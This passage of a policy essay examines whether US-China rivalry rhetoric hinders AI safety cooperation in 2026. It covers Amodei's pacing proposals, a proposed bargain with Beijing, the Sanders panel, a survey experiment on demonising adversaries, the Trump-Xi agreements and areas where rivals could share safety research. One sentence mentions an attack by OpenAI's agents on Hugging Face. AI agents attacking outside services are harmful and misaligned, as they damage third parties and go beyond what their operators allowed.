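Competition with China still limits how far Amodei would slow down. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He describes the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's reply to the objection that China won't slow down as saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China, is far enough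 ahead to take reasonable precautions, and has to balance the fear of China against the need for safety. Amodei also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which deal with chips and export controls.

Balancing the two dangers is a looser test than the September rule, which never let safety outweigh the lead. Amodei also writes that if Anthropic concluded that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Anthropic could stop alone without breaking his rule, as long as other American labs carried on. But if every American lab reached the same conclusion, the rule would require them to keep going once they had used up their lead. He doesn't say which commitment would take priority.

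Mowshowitz supports most of the proposals but thinks Anthropic's own standards are "woefully inadequate". He also thinks Anthropic encourages everyone else to go faster by trying to lead on safety from the front of the field.

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which labs would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh points out that they give the government no role and suggest no way to enforce the limits. Both companies now agree that progress should be slower, but only Amodei has asked Congress for an agency that could stop his company.

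### Why China might refuse

If the United States and China both slowed to the same fraction of their normal pace, the gap between them would never close, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing won't accept such terms. It proposes that Washington threaten to throttle Chinese AI, then offer to drop the threat in exchange for a deal that slows both sides. China would then be comparing the deal with a race in which the United States actively held it back, so it would be more likely to reconsider refusing.

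Chip controls are the obvious way to slow China down, but the bargain differs from Amodei's plan in how it would use them. If the United States keeps its export controls whatever China does, China is neither punished for refusing a deal nor rewarded for agreeing to one. A threat is useful only if the United States can carry it out and is willing to drop it. It has room to tighten its controls, since Trump has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Relaxing them as a reward is riskier, because the United States can't recover chips from Chinese data centres if China breaks its promise.

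A ceiling on capabilities should appeal to Beijing more than equal cuts in speed, because the leader would have to wait at the ceiling while the follower caught up. Amodei's thresholds and OpenAI's shared limits could both develop into something like this if China joined. The United States would give up its lead, at least for a time, but AI development would stop at a level people could still control. Someone who fears a loss of control more than a Chinese lead might think that a good trade. By Amodei's reasoning, it would be acceptable only if Washington could verify that Chinese labs had stopped at the ceiling too.

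## Effects on international cooperation on safety

A deal to halt AI development at an agreed level would need American and Chinese experts to work out how each country could check that the other was complying. Transformer argues that the race narrative is undermining this kind of cooperation just when the world most needs it.

The narrative could hinder cooperation on safety in three ways. Americans who talk to Chinese counterparts might suffer politically for it. People in China who argue for safety measures might lose influence at home. Officials might also spend so much time on who is ahead that they never address safety. The evidence for each is different, and some events in 2026 count against all three.

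### The price of inviting Chinese scientists

On 29 April 2026, Bernie Sanders held a discussion at the Capitol with Max Tegmark and David Krueger, scientists from North American universities, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, scientists from Beijing. Zeng said nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue wanted the United States and China to find "safe zones" for joint work, such as safety standards, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". A transcript appears in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

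Attacks on Sanders began before the event. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised him for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, complained that Sanders was offering China "a seat at the table" just after Beijing had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus (Fox News, 2026). A *Washington Post* editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

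The critics had a point about the guests, since Xue chairs an expert committee backed by China's science ministry and isn't simply an independent academic. But Americans who want to know what Beijing might agree to have to talk to people with such connections. Some of the hostility also had little to do with China. Sanders had proposed a ban on new data centres the month before, and even the Democratic senator Mark Warner called the idea "idiocy".

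Sanders seems to have suffered little for convening American and Chinese scientists. In Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), he replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down too. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that by September he was at a Washington summit with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. However, Sanders is a famous senator with a safe seat. A junior official or a researcher who depends on federal grants has more to lose, and nobody can count the meetings that such people decided not to hold. In April, Responsible Statecraft considered Sanders the only prominent politician asking for serious international cooperation on AI risk.

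Five months after the panel, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and proposed that their governments warn each other about AI incidents. The consequences of talking to China evidently depend on who does it.

### An experiment on demonising an adversary

In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He also mentioned a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. He didn't name the study, but his description fits *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025).

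Ghosn and Bayram recruited 1,000 Americans in October and November 2018 and analysed the answers of 908. All participants read about the terrorist group ISIS, then read that America's top general and the CIA director thought the United States had to cooperate with Iran to defeat it in Syria. They also read about an invented senator, John Ramsey, who had opposed cooperation but now agreed it was necessary. A random half read that Ramsey had earlier called Iran's government "a messianic apocalyptic cult" and said that any agreement with it was "akin to an agreement with the devil". The other half read that he had only said the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. Ghosn and Bayram also randomly varied Ramsey's party.

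The table gives the share of people who supported cooperation with Iran, calculated from the statistical model that Ghosn and Bayram fitted to the answers.

| Ramsey's party | He had only opposed cooperation | He had also demonised Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 73% | 52% |
| Democrat | 69% | 62% |

A 21-point fall in support is large for two sentences about a fictional politician. The fall is much smaller when the politician is a Democrat, perhaps because people think of Republicans as the tougher party and take their warnings more seriously. Even at the lowest point, about half of respondents still supported cooperation.

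The result is hard to apply to Amodei. Both versions of Ramsey started out completely opposed to cooperation, so the experiment measures what demonising adds to a flat refusal. "Authoritarian" and "grave danger" are harsh, but they describe a government's system and the threat it poses, and are milder than a comparison with the devil. The experiment can't show whether these terms reduce support compared with saying nothing about China. The study Falcucci seems to have had in mind therefore supports a warning against extreme language more than it supports his complaint.

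Tone may affect support for cooperation even when the facts are right. *Angry Rhetoric*, by Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo, argues from survey experiments that belligerent language about leaving the World Trade Organization lowers support for the organization, whatever the content of the argument. But GovAI's 2019 experiment, the only one to test the AI race directly, found that a nationalist article had little effect on whether Americans wanted to cooperate with China.

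### Chinese advocates of safety

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI", and said this made things very hard for people in China trying to argue for safety guardrails.

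An official in Beijing who proposes a slow and expensive safety test has to explain why China should accept it while the US government is promising to dominate AI. American opponents of regulation likewise argue that the United States should not accept such tests while China is seeking to dominate.

The evidence, though, is one remark by an unnamed person, passed on by someone who already thought the race narrative was harmful. Other events at the same conference suggest the damage was limited. Xue told Sanders's panel that Chinese AI companies had signed an updated set of voluntary safety commitments at the conference. Zeng added that ten ministries had recently issued rules for AI that imitates human companions, partly to protect children. Zeng has also publicly supported a call to stop developing superintelligence, and he still runs his institute.

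None of these measures requires a Chinese lab to slow down. If American talk of dominance weakens safety advocates in China, it would do so mainly when they propose something that would slow development, such as a limit on capabilities. Outsiders can't see which such proposals Chinese officials have considered and dropped.

American policy can also make safety look like a pretext. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Amodei asks for safety rules and restrictions on China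 in the same essays, so a Chinese official who likes the rules has to show that he isn't helping with the restrictions.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment report that Washington officials constantly ask them who is winning, which suggests that the race gets more attention than the risks. But AI risk came up at all three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026.

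| Meeting | Result on AI | What was in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The delegations discussed guardrails | AI was missing from the first day's official summaries |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | A White House fact sheet that doesn't define an incident |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans should stay involved in military decisions | Nothing released after the talks |

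On the flight home from the Beijing summit in May, Trump confirmed that AI guardrails had been on the agenda. The Next Web (2026) took this as a signal about procedure more than a policy announcement, but a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought the start of institution-building was one of the summit's most profound results. Bessent also stressed the "utmost importance" of keeping the American lead, according to The News International's *Trump’s Beijing summit 2026* (2026).

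The most cooperation came in September, when the US and China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the fact sheet, which says the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and hold the next exchange by November. Both sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The channel's value will depend on what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the American side had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face might not have qualified, because it did little damage, but it helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. Warnings about near misses may be more useful than warnings about disasters, because there is still time to act on them.

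The Shenzhen agreement is known mainly from an interview that Bessent gave afterwards. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of it. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. A drone that chose its own targets would break the first version but could satisfy the second if a general had ordered the operation. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

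These results are modest, but the China argument may not be the main reason. When the dialogue began, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". The administration has also asked the G20 group of large economies, which includes most of America's closest allies, not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump dislikes international rules of any kind, so he would probably have resisted a binding AI treaty even if China had been a friendly democracy.

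Belief in a race doesn't rule out agreements either. Biden's officials were preoccupied with reaching AGI before China, but their government held formal talks on AI with Beijing in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks were supposed to continue, but when American and Chinese officials met in September 2026, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI. Some of the cooperation Biden started may have been lost simply because his successor had no interest in continuing it.

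### Safety research that rivals can share

Researchers, as well as governments, can cooperate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, and it was still ahead in 2022. However, most American safety papers have no foreign authors.

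This is reassuring about the years when Washington imposed its first chip controls. But Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their results don't show what effect the lab leaders' campaign has had since 2024.

They also ask which safety topics rivals can work on together without too much risk. Joint research could make AI more capable in general, help the rival, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do damage. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as a safety technique but also made chatbots much more useful. Of the four areas they examine, they judge verification and shared protocols the easiest to cooperate on.

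| Area | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Each country pushes for standards that suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power for safety experiments | A rival uses it to build stronger models |
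| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon | The test itself reveals sensitive knowledge |

Verification is safer because it mostly confirms a claim already made. Similarly, members of the Open Skies Treaty could photograph each other's territory from the air only with certified cameras of an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance what the others would see. A rival might still hide a flaw in a jointly built verification system and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

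Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, so he has a professional interest in the subject. But the ranking doesn't depend on trusting China, and someone who wants a large American lead could accept most of it. The easiest topics are also the ones governments need next, because the September channel has no definition of an incident and the third step of Amodei's plan, coordination with authoritarian states, depends on verification.

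The United States has shared safety technology from a position of strength before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of the locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons themselves, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too.

### Lab leaders who want both

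Demis Hassabis has probably combined the two positions the longest. On 4 February 2025, he and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, described a global competition for AI leadership in a post and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", without naming China. The post also announced new AI principles that dropped Google's earlier promise not to build AI for weapons, which made the company more useful to the American military.

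Hassabis has also called repeatedly for international standards. He has suggested a joint research centre for AGI modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor dangerous projects. Wanting democracies to build the best AI is consistent with wanting everyone to follow the same safety rules. But the post said that companies and governments with shared values should work together, whereas an inspection agency is most useful for countries that don't share them. Hassabis hasn't said what democracies should give up if China agrees to inspections only on condition that they stop trying to stay ahead.

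OpenAI's recent position is similar. Two days before the September summit, Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said she was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China on AI and described communication between the two countries as a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026).

Amodei and Altman both spoke to the UN Security Council the next day, eleven days after the essay that Falcucci criticised. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Amodei said that "no nation can manage this alone" and proposed starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and after that a global system of alerts. Whether or not the democracies-versus-China argument crowds out cooperation in general, its most prominent proponents still support cooperation.

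The democracies-versus-China argument may still weaken support for cooperation among the lab leaders' listeners. A member of Congress can take Amodei's warning about China as a reason to vote for chip controls and ignore the rest of what he says, which is easier than supporting talks with Beijing. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps says that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition. She thinks this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together", and she expects only small steps for now.

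### Whether a lead helps in a negotiation

Amodei would reply to this complaint that talks succeed when the other side has a reason to make concessions, and that a lead in AI and control over chips therefore do more for cooperation than polite language does.

American chips give Washington something to bargain with, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. But China has leverage too, because American manufacturers need its rare earths. By May, according to DigiChina, the United States had eased some chip controls, and China had suspended its rare earth controls until November. American leverage may be shrinking. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind.

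Nuclear history gives the idea little support. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed to put atomic energy under international control and then give up its weapons. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to accept inspections and stop its own programme while America was still armed. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. By then each also had satellites that could count the other's missiles, so better verification may explain the agreement just as well as parity does. Still, the Soviet Union rejected a deal in 1946 that would have kept it behind, and Amodei's plan has much the same problem with China.

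A government can also keep the leverage of its chip controls while describing them as a precaution, rather than calling the other side an existential enemy. Falcucci accepts that Amodei's case for export controls may be sound, but he objects to putting the threat first and would emphasise what both countries stand to lose.

Even the harshest rhetoric doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but in 1987 he signed a treaty with it that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles.

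### Separating the words from the rivalry

The United States and China would distrust each other whatever Amodei and Altman said. The two countries' disputes over Taiwan, trade, hacking and human rights make cooperation harder and hostile language more common. Cooperation would therefore be lower in hostile years even if hostile language had no effect, so comparing those years with friendlier ones can't show how much of the decline the language caused.

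The timing also gives little support to the idea that lab leaders' rhetoric weakened cooperation. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a Stanford study of CNN and Fox News transcripts, found that both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat between 2010 and 2020. The lab leaders' campaign came later, so many Americans had already heard most of the message. Xue, who has good reason to blame American rhetoric, gave Sanders's panel three explanations for weak international cooperation on AI, of which only the last has much to do with the race narrative: governments are uncertain about the risks, technology moves faster than they do, and geopolitics gets in the way.

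The events of 2026 are a rough test of whether harsh rhetoric prevents cooperation, because official contact increased while the rivalry and the rhetoric continued. Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger less than two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington. In November, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview in which he praised the military agreement, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new American restrictions on AI chips the day after the leaders met. Rhetoric from the labs couldn't prevent talks once both presidents wanted them. It may still have made the talks less ambitious, and no comparison can rule that out.

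The evidence is therefore strongest for political harm to individuals, since the attacks on Sanders are on the record, although he withstood them. The claim about Chinese safety advocates is plausible but has very little evidence behind it. The claim that competition has displaced safety from the agenda was more convincing at the start of 2026 than it is now. The race narrative may still displace measures more demanding than a dialogue, such as inspections or a shared limit on capabilities.

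If the language does even a little harm, Amodei could easily reduce it by making the same case for export controls in Falcucci's terms, as protection against a danger both countries face. But those controls probably win votes in Congress because of fear of China, and a milder argument might win fewer.
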